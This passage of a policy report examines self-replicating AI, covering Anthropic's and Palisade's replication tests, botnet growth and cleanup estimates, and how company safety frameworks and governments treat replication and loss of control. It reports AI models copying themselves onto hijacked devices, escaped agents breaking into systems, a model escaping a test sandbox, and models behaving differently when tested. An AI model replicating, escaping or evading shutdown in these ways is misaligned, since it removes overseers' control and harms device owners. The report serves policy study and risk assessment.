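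GLM-5.2 is also much too large for a TV box. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. Switching off that server would presumably have ended the spread. As in Palisade's test of Opus, the new machines received a weaker model than the one that installed it.

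The small models could do many of the steps but could not reliably complete the chain, so the smallest model that can replicate is still larger than the largest one that cheap devices can run. Anthropic forecast that small models would close this gap by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that models able to carry their own weights might follow soon afterwards. The forecast also assumes that success on simulated devices will transfer to real ones.

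#### How fast and how large such a network could grow

Anthropic expects a self-replicating model to spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. To estimate how large it could grow, the team used Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. If each copy of the model needed 15 boxes, a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies. One copy would need about 17 doublings to reach that number, which would take about 12 weeks at five days per doubling. Growth would then stop unless the model found more devices.

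Anthropic says such a network would be difficult to shut down because it has no central point. People could still clean up devices one household at a time. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures on Mirai, a botnet from 2016. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when customers received no notice. If people cleaned devices at a steady rate, quarantine could shrink a network that took more than about four days to double. Without quarantine or notices, cleanup could shrink only a network that took more than about a week to double. Anthropic estimates a doubling time of "days", so the outcome could depend on how quickly internet providers act.

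### Objections to the tests

Critics object that the targets were much weaker than a well-run computer network. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, makes this point about Anthropic's test in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. He adds that Mirai already spread across many kinds of device, although people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. An AI model might make those adaptations itself, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly.

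Many real devices are weak too. Kimwolf spread to millions of them without AI, and some of the cheap boxes left the factory with almost no protection. The tests are therefore more informative about neglected household devices than about company networks or data centres. Anthropic suggested that future replicators might break into data centres, but The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the company's experiments did not show this.

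The size of leading models is a stronger objection. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to self-replicate. Large transfers would also be easy to notice. The Qwen weights in Palisade's test were about 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Anthropic considers such traffic an advantage for defenders.

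Smaller models are easier to copy. At four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters occupies about 15 gigabytes, which the same connection could transfer in 20 minutes. An agent could also avoid copying weights by using a commercial model through stolen accounts, but the company that runs the model could then cut off its access.

Splitting a model across devices creates another difficulty. Each TV box held only two layers of Gemma, so the model would stop if any box went offline, unless another box held the same layers. Bailey calls the term "self-replicating" somewhat of a misnomer here, because a conventional worm puts a complete copy on each machine.

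Anthropic's own figures largely support the sceptics on computing power. Its 133,000 copies would together have at most the power of about 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips that data centres use for AI, which is far too little to run an advanced model at any scale or to train a better one. A slow network could still do damage, since the Mirai botnet disrupted large parts of the internet in 2016 using routers and cameras. Bailey expects AI mainly to make botnets cheaper to build, which would change "the economics between attackers and defenders" without giving attackers new powers.

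Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He also said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells closed models and the post warns about open ones. Freedom Bunker argues that the research builds a case for restricting open-weight releases, although Anthropic denies ever calling for a ban.

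Martin's charge applies more to the warning than to the experiments. Anthropic published the main limitations of its tests, and Palisade, which does not sell models, found that an open model could complete the chain in Palisade's test setup. Palisade released its code, so others can check the result. The forecast has less independent support. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, told Engadget that he would have expected the danger around the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the scenario is reasonable to study but says nobody yet knows how likely it is.

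### Copies still need computers that people make

None of these tests involved making or maintaining hardware. Fudan's researchers provided the server, and Anthropic's team bought its TV boxes from a manufacturer. The copies still depended on existing computers.

If a replicator occupied two million TV boxes, people stopped making new ones, and a fifth of the remaining boxes failed each year, about 215,000 would be left after ten years. That would be enough for some 14,000 copies of a model that needs 15 boxes per copy. A model with perfect scores on every test described here would lose boxes at the same rate.

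However, a replicator does not need a closed production loop to survive as long as people keep buying devices and supplying electricity. It may survive because owners are reluctant to unplug useful machines. The tests are therefore relevant to whether people could lose control of software, but not to whether AI systems could do without human industry. To test the latter, researchers could put robots in charge of a small data centre and its power plant, and measure how long both ran before a person had to make a repair or deliver a part.

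## How AI developers' safety frameworks use self-replication

METR began testing for replication in 2023, partly to help developers decide when a model needs tighter security and monitoring. Anthropic made replication a threshold in its first safety framework the same year but has since dropped it. OpenAI treats replication as a subject for research. Both companies now have thresholds for models that could automate AI research.

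### METR's argument for a threshold

ARA, as Kinniment and colleagues define it, includes earning money, whether by honest work or online crime, and self-improvement as well as copying.

They argue for a threshold because self-replication limits how much harm people can rule out in advance. A developer that runs every copy of a model can count the copies, watch them and switch them off. Once copies multiply outside human control, any estimate of possible harm must allow for thousands or millions of them working for years. The copies could spend their earnings on more copies, retrain themselves or possibly train a more advanced successor. Some might get better at a dangerous task, such as designing biological weapons. Even crimes that take little skill, such as blackmail, could do serious damage if enough copies committed them.

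A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year. For 100 copies, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.01 per cent. For a million copies, it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

This treats the copies as independent, but they share the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail would probably make many fail at once.

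METR's definition did not require a system to be able to escape from its developer, because someone might steal or leak the weights, and the developer would still want to know what the model could do outside. Thieves could also retrain the model to bring out abilities its developer had never seen. If the definition had required escape, a model could have stayed below the threshold just because its developer had good security, and that result would no longer have applied after a theft.

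### How Anthropic dropped its replication threshold

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A critic in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* recalls that it placed a model in ASL-3 if the model could carry out various precursors of autonomous replication. Reaching that level automatically triggered stricter safeguards.

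Anthropic tested its models against a warning line set below the threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, quotes the rule from one of the company's evaluation reports. The model had to reach 50 per cent overall success on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A task counted only if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of its attempts has about an even chance of meeting that condition, so the line was low, as a warning should be. Critics disputed whether Anthropic later treated this line as the threshold itself. The commentary concludes that the company had not clearly changed its policy, but had either chosen a poor warning test or changed its mind about the tasks.

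In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would run further tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but it no longer had to apply them automatically. The critic in the online discussion found the change unsettling and complained that Anthropic had not explained it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does give a reason. The company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it had since concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not call for ASL-3. The changelog gives no evidence for this conclusion.

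The same revision introduced a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic feared that such systems might improve faster than it could test them. It also thought they might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. In March 2025, it split this threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

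Anthropic's main concern had also shifted from copies outside its control to AI systems working inside the company. When it revised its security standard in May 2025, it explained that the dangers it associated with automated research generally did not depend on stolen weights but came from AI systems that might sabotage its work from within. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its analysis of autonomy with the same problem, under the heading of misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

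Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, fix what had not and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Among other changes, the policy no longer lists the exact safeguards that future models would need, because the company found such lists too rigid. It now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make about a model's safety.

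Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The document mentions replication only in its changelog.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), describes itself as a living document for tracking, evaluating and forecasting catastrophic risks and protecting against them. The second version, published in April 2025, separates Tracked Categories from Research Categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

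OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It includes self-improvement because that capability could create new challenges for human control. It places autonomous replication in a research category, for risks that are poorly understood or lack adequate tests. After its safety advisers reviewed o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under this version, OpenAI reported that neither reached the High threshold in any tracked category, but that result did not cover replication.

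The lack of tests is a weaker reason than it was in 2025, because Palisade and Anthropic have now tested the whole replication process. But both used poorly protected targets, so OpenAI could still argue that nobody has measured how well a model would spread on ordinary networks.

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in an upcoming model. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Containment matters for replication because it makes it harder for a model to reach other computers. But OpenAI was responding to its models' hacking abilities,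 and the announcement did not present self-replication as the problem.

The framework had left OpenAI poorly prepared for this decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet specified what it would do about Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might have Critical capabilities.

### One model under two frameworks

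Suppose a new model passes nine out of ten replication tests. It can rent a server, install itself and stay online for weeks, but it cannot do the work of a professional AI researcher.

| Framework | Status of replication | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Firm threshold | Stricter safeguards apply automatically |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Early warning | More tests, faster work on safeguards |
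| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold of its own | The result may count as evidence in a risk analysis |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research category | No automatic safeguard |

In the July 2026 policy, the threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to covering self-replication. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable of some independent action and deception. Passing replication tests is evidence that a model can act independently, but not that anyone relies on it. If the threshold applied, Anthropic would report on the model's abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them. Anthropic expects to be able to argue that its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee this.

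Under OpenAI's framework, replication alone triggers no requirements if the model rents its second computer. But if the model breaks into one, as the models in Palisade's test did, its hacking ability may reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. If it does, OpenAI must have security controls in place, and it must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that large-scale use inside the company probably requires safeguards against misalignment too.

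The thresholds in Anthropic's policy do not include cybersecurity, so breaking into computer systems would not change Anthropic's formal response. The same model could therefore need new safeguards before release at OpenAI, while Anthropic would only have to analyse and report the risk. Either company could do more than its framework requires.

### Is replication dangerous without harmful aims?

One view is that developers should test for harmful aims and dangerous skills and treat copying as an ordinary computing task, because a model that earned money honestly and rented its own servers might copy itself many times without hurting anyone. Anthropic's 2024 judgment that basic replication did not need ASL-3 safeguards is consistent with this view.

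Kinniment and colleagues argue that replication could amplify harm in two cases, when people deliberately use AI systems to do damage and when a badly misaligned system acts by itself. They do not assume that the copies have harmful aims of their own. In the first case, tests of the original model's aims offer little protection, because whoever steals the weights can retrain the model. The means of replication can also cause harm whatever the model's aims, for example to the owners of devices hijacked to run copies.

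Both sides can agree that self-replication increases the harm a model's other abilities can do. A self-copying model with few other skills would be a nuisance, while one that could help make biological weapons would be far more dangerous than the same model on a company's own servers. This suggests testing replication together with other abilities. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for weapons separately and does not lower them for a model that can also copy itself.

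### Automated AI research as an alternative threshold

Anthropic now gives automated research the role that replication once had. Its threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly the cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the pace, it would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

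The main argument for this threshold is that faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, whereas a model that can only copy itself does not have this effect.

The main difficulty with the research threshold is measurement. A replication test has a clear result, because the second machine either runs a working copy or does not. For the research threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI systems did much of the research but other sources of progress slowed down and the overall pace stayed the same, because the trend might just continue.

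Even experts with access to the company's data could not determine whether it had crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The next day, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the second was based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The second was also the more important, but it was not in the model's documentation.

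OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which draws sharper criticism, requires progress at five times the usual pace for several months. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, this would allow about three years' worth of progress before the threshold applied, the equivalent of seven months at that pace. The critique also objects that OpenAI does not define "several months", and that outside evaluators checked GPT-5.5 on the other tracked categories but not on self-improvement.

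It proposes a halt once a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be easier to check than the pace of a whole field, but evaluators would need enough two-month tasks, and people would have to spend months on each one to establish how long it takes.

A research threshold would also miss some replicators. For example, Anthropic warned that small models might soon spread across household devices, and these models are nowhere near able to replace its scientists. A developer concerned about both automated research and self-replication therefore needs a test for each.

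### Whether voluntary rules bind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The February 2026 rewrite made this commitment conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

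Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so replication alone would not trigger either one. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A close race against one careless competitor meets neither condition, although a delay would put the company at the greatest disadvantage in that situation.

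Critics can also point out that the companies judge their own compliance. When Anthropic reviewed its policy's first year, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and made the rules more flexible. Outside review partly addresses this concern, but the policy does not require it for every risk report. It does require one when a report covers a model beyond the research threshold and omits important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review of any report, though that review may stay private.

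Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026. It answers complaints about the changes by saying that nobody knows enough yet to set permanent rules. Google DeepMind is on the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said covers more kinds of risk and assesses them in a more refined way. Revision can correct a badly chosen threshold, and the first replication threshold was admittedly provisional. But revision also lets a company relax a threshold just as a model is about to reach it.

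Companies sometimes hold back without a rule forcing them to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may work on AI research. Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident. The pause shows that restraint is possible despite competition, but Anthropic chose how long it would last and could also choose to end it.

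Amodei does not think voluntary commitments are enough. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that he wants regulators to be able to stop the training or release of models that fail safety requirements. He also proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable model help improve its successors, which is several times longer than the wait Anthropic is trying.

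### Robots and physical production

Anthropic is the only one of these developers known to name robotics in its thresholds. Its threshold for automated research covers fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, the company tests only AI research, because current systems are probably strongest in that field and their abilities there are easier to assess.

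The robotics provision concerns research, whereas a production loop closes when machines take over building and repair. A model could greatly speed up robot design while people still ran every mine and chip plant. Robots could also gradually replace those people without any sudden acceleration in research. Cotra proposes measuring how much of production still needs human work, which neither Anthropic's thresholds nor OpenAI's tracked categories do.

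Anthropic's usage policy, which sets rules for customers, comes closer to addressing how to shut robots down. From 12 November 2026, anyone who uses Claude to run potentially dangerous autonomous equipment must be able to monitor and stop it, and the equipment must remain safe if Claude disconnects, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. As reported, the rule covers the equipment a customer operates. A factory could give every robot a working stop button and still be hard to shut down if the robots could build replacements faster than people stopped them.

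## Why governments treat self-replication as a safety threshold

Governments have written about self-replication since 2023, but none of the main official texts sets a level of self-replication at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Most only list it as a risk. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report test results on it. A European code of practice comes closest to a threshold, because companies that follow it set their own limits for the broader danger of loss of control.

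### Texts that only name the risk

On 30 October 2023, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In it, they ask the companies to look out for several dangers, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" (text hosted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes the code as voluntary guidance.

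The same words appear in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists them among the risks that "international approaches" have identified so far, so the drafters seem to have taken them from the G7. A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but it creates no duty. The Act's articles require developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety or society. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, developers should evaluate these models before first putting them on the market. A company that never considered self-replication might struggle to show that it had assessed the risks properly.

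At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight. The examples in their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe and to prepare proposals before the next summit, in France.

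Countries at the Seoul summit agreed only to look for shared thresholds, although the UK government, which co-chaired the summit, announced that they had agreed for the first time to develop them. The French summit in February 2025 ended without any shared thresholds. The Seoul statement is a political declaration with no legal force. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

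Four months later, TC260, the Chinese national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which includes a short paragraph on AI becoming uncontrollable. The official English version describes a risk of AI "conducting self-replication", acquiring outside resources, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". The Chinese wording may be more cautious. China Media Project (2024) translates the opening as "it is not ruled out that", which presents the scenario as a future possibility.

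The framework lists this danger under "ethical risks", along with discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. The first countermeasure it gives for such risks is to filter training data and check a model's outputs, which would do little about copies already running elsewhere. *China*, an overview of the framework by the lawyer Dehao Zhang, describes it as general guidance, not a binding law or a national standard.

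A second version followed in September 2025. The passage China Daily quotes adds that AI might make sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence before copying itself and competing with humanity for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the new version also adopts "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle of governance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards office in China, describes detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, but the framework's sentence on self-replication still contains no test or limit.

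### The revoked American reporting rule

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed the day the G7 code appeared, had more legal force than the code. It required the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. The reports had to cover any tests developers had run on biological weapons, hacking, the use of software to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

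The order did not require companies to run a replication test, only to report the results if they did. After reporting them, a company could release even a model that had copied itself in every test. The list also applied only until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on testing, after which companies would report results under that guidance.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service compares it with a June 2026 order. The new order expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models, mainly for cybersecurity, and does not require a licence or approval before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the government's existing tests also rely on voluntary agreements and focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

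### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-replication as a possible source of this risk, alongside deception, self-improvement and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to deal with loss of control in several steps:

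1. It works out scenarios in which people could lose control of its model.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It defines "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of ability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
4. It decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable.
5. It goes ahead only if the answer is yes. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it.

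These tiers are true capability thresholds because they determine whether a company may proceed. But each company writes its own, and the code requires tiers for loss of control as a whole rather than self-replication specifically. The code would allow one developer to set a tier at a model copying itself to a second computer, and another to count copying only if the model also hid from its operators.

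The code also has security rules against "self-exfiltration", in which a model moves its own weights out of secure storage. The rules don't apply to a model if a more capable one is already free to download, or once the developer publishes the model's weights. The Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's test were already public, so no security rule could have kept their weights in one place.

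Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act's duties are binding either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as one way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba and Z.ai, whose open models completed replication tests, are not on the list.

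### Thresholds for computing power

The numerical thresholds in the American order and the AI Act measure how much computing went into training a model. The American reporting duty began at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In the EU, a model above a set amount of training compute counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The people who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter put that amount at 10²⁵ operations in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

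A small model can fall far below both limits and still copy itself. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The smallest model to replicate in the Fudan study had 14 billion parameters. If a model of that size trained on 18 trillion tokens, it would have used

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is about a seventh of the European threshold and a sixty-sixth of the American one. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it would first have to know about them.

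The American order also required companies to report large computing clusters, defined as machines in one data centre that could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Anthropic's hypothetical network of two million TV boxes would have at most the power of about 40 H100 chips, each of which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The network would be about 2,500 times too weak to meet the definition, and it would not be in one data centre. Both governments chose these limits to find the developers of the most powerful models, and they are much less useful for finding small models that spread.

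### The red line drawn in Beijing

Scientists had asked for a stricter limit in March 2024, when Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on catastrophic AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement with five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The first was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This applied to both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The other four covered power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception of a system's own developers.

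The red line forbids an ability, whereas the governments' texts only identify a danger. It also covers more than copying, because a model would cross it by training an equally capable successor without approval. But the statement was an appeal by individuals, and no government has made it law.

The Beijing meeting may have influenced the Seoul ministers, who met ten weeks later and also used the phrase "explicit human approval". They took their other key term, autonomous replication and adaptation, from work by METR and other evaluators. China's 2024 framework also puts self-replication next to the pursuit of power, as the scientists in Beijing had. These similarities suggest influence, but neither the Seoul statement nor the Chinese framework cites the meeting. Official interest in the subject also predates the meeting, since the American order and the G7 code came five months earlier.

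Bengio is one link between the Beijing statement and the EU code, having signed the statement and later chaired one of the groups that drafted the code's safety chapter. The red line also gave researchers a threshold to test against. Pan and his colleagues at Fudan titled an earlier paper on their work *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*.

That title shows a difficulty with banning an ability. If the line forbids models from being able to set up a working copy of themselves, several public models have already crossed it, and nobody can recall every copy of them. If it forbids only copying without approval, most published tests have not shown a violation, because the researchers told the models to replicate. The exceptions are the Fudan trials in which systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction.

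### The reasons governments give

The official texts only briefly explain why self-replication is dangerous. The clearest reason they give is loss of oversight. The Seoul ministers treat replication as one way for a model to escape human supervision. The EU code treats it as something that could leave people unable to shut a model down, and neither presents copying as harmful in itself.

Under the EU code, companies should also consider whether a risk could develop faster than people can respond, set off chain reactions, or be "difficult or impossible to reverse". These considerations apply to every systemic risk in the code, including weapons and cyberattacks. They are clearly relevant to replication because any surviving copies can make more.

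Self-replicating AI could spread across borders until no single government could stop it. None of the texts states this outright, although the Seoul ministers did call for international cooperation on AI risks in general. A court can order the removal of copies from servers in its own country but not from servers abroad, so one country that cannot or will not act could undo the work of the rest. Suppose copies are spread evenly over ten countries and nine of them remove every copy. The copies in the tenth country could restore the original number in about 3.3 doublings, or about 17 days if they double every five days.

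European officials give the fullest argument for acting early. The code refers to the precautionary principle, under which people may guard against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. Under the code, companies should consider current trends and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier any of those models has reached. Acting early matters more for replication than for many other risks because a developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but cannot withdraw copies it does not control.

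The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, is the nearest thing to a shared scientific basis for these policies. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with support from about 30 governments. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. In February 2026, the report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without help. It also said that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

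The Fudan results do not contradict that judgment, because a model can install a copy on a computer that researchers provided and still be unable to pay for servers, avoid detection and recover from repeated removal. But the report predates much of the evidence, including Palisade's test in May and the intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July, so its assessment of what current systems can do needs updating. Still, none of these events shows a model surviving for long against people trying to remove it.

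### How the four approaches differ

| | Main text on self-replication | What it asks of developers | Force at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order, 2023 | Report any test results | Revoked |
| European Union | Code of practice, 2025 | Set risk tiers for loss of control and stop if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary, but linked to binding law |
| United Kingdom | Seoul statement, 2024 | Work with governments on thresholds | Political declaration |
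| China | Safety framework, 2025 | Follow guidance on preventing loss of control | Guidance |

Of the four, only the EU combines a legal duty to assess large-scale risks with detailed guidance on how to do it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may indicate the norms that AI developers worldwide will be expected to follow. American policy has instead moved from compulsory reports to voluntary tests.

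Britain has influenced the subject mainly through testing and diplomacy. Its AI Security Institute built RepliBench, and around 1 December 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The agreement would aim to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI benefits the public.

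Burnham was talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, not about self-replication. Anthropic moved its priorities in the same direction when it replaced its replication threshold with one for automated research. Burnham's principle would cover both dangers, but it is a political call and does not bind developers.

Chinese leaders use similar language. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. Chinese guidelines from May already required developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing official concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models.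 The concern about open-source models is awkward for China because its companies lead in publishing them.

### Objections to rules on self-replication

The official wording is arguably vague. Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a program when demand rises, and none of the official texts explains how this differs from a model replicating itself. The broader term, "loss of control", is no clearer. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of it for AI. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reviewed existing definitions and then proposed its own scale, from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control.

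The Seoul wording offers a partial answer, because it covers only replication without explicit human approval. An engineer who sets up automatic copying has approved it. But a manager might tell an agent to keep a service running no matter what, and the agent might rent servers abroad and install itself there. The manager approved the goal but never considered the method. A workable rule would have to state what people must approve, such as each new location or a maximum number of copies. To decide what counts as a copy, regulators could use the Fudan definition, which is a separate running copy that does not depend on the original.

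Verification is harder because a test can show that a model is able to replicate, but not that it is unable to. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of failing all ten trials in a ten-trial test. A tester would need 299 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Outside the laboratory, a model on thousands of devices could make that many attempts in a day. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may show only how a model behaves under observation.

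The EU code addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to try to draw out a model's full abilities, guard against models that deliberately underperform, and give independent evaluators access. Outside testing can reveal what models are able to do. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Running more trials would also be a small expense for a company that trains large models, since 299 trials at the Fudan limit of two hours each would take about 600 hours of machine time.

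Tests also go out of date. Burnham cited findings by the institute that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February it was doubling in under five. The EU code requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. If task length doubled every five months, it would grow more than fivefold between annual reviews. Companies must also run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's development, but between annual reviews their models could still pass a tier that had looked distant.

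The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* argued that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that private companies needed freedom from red tape to keep America ahead. This objection is weak against the order's section on replication, under which companies only had to share results they already had. It is stronger against the EU code, which calls for scenarios, risk estimates, outside evaluators and long reports.

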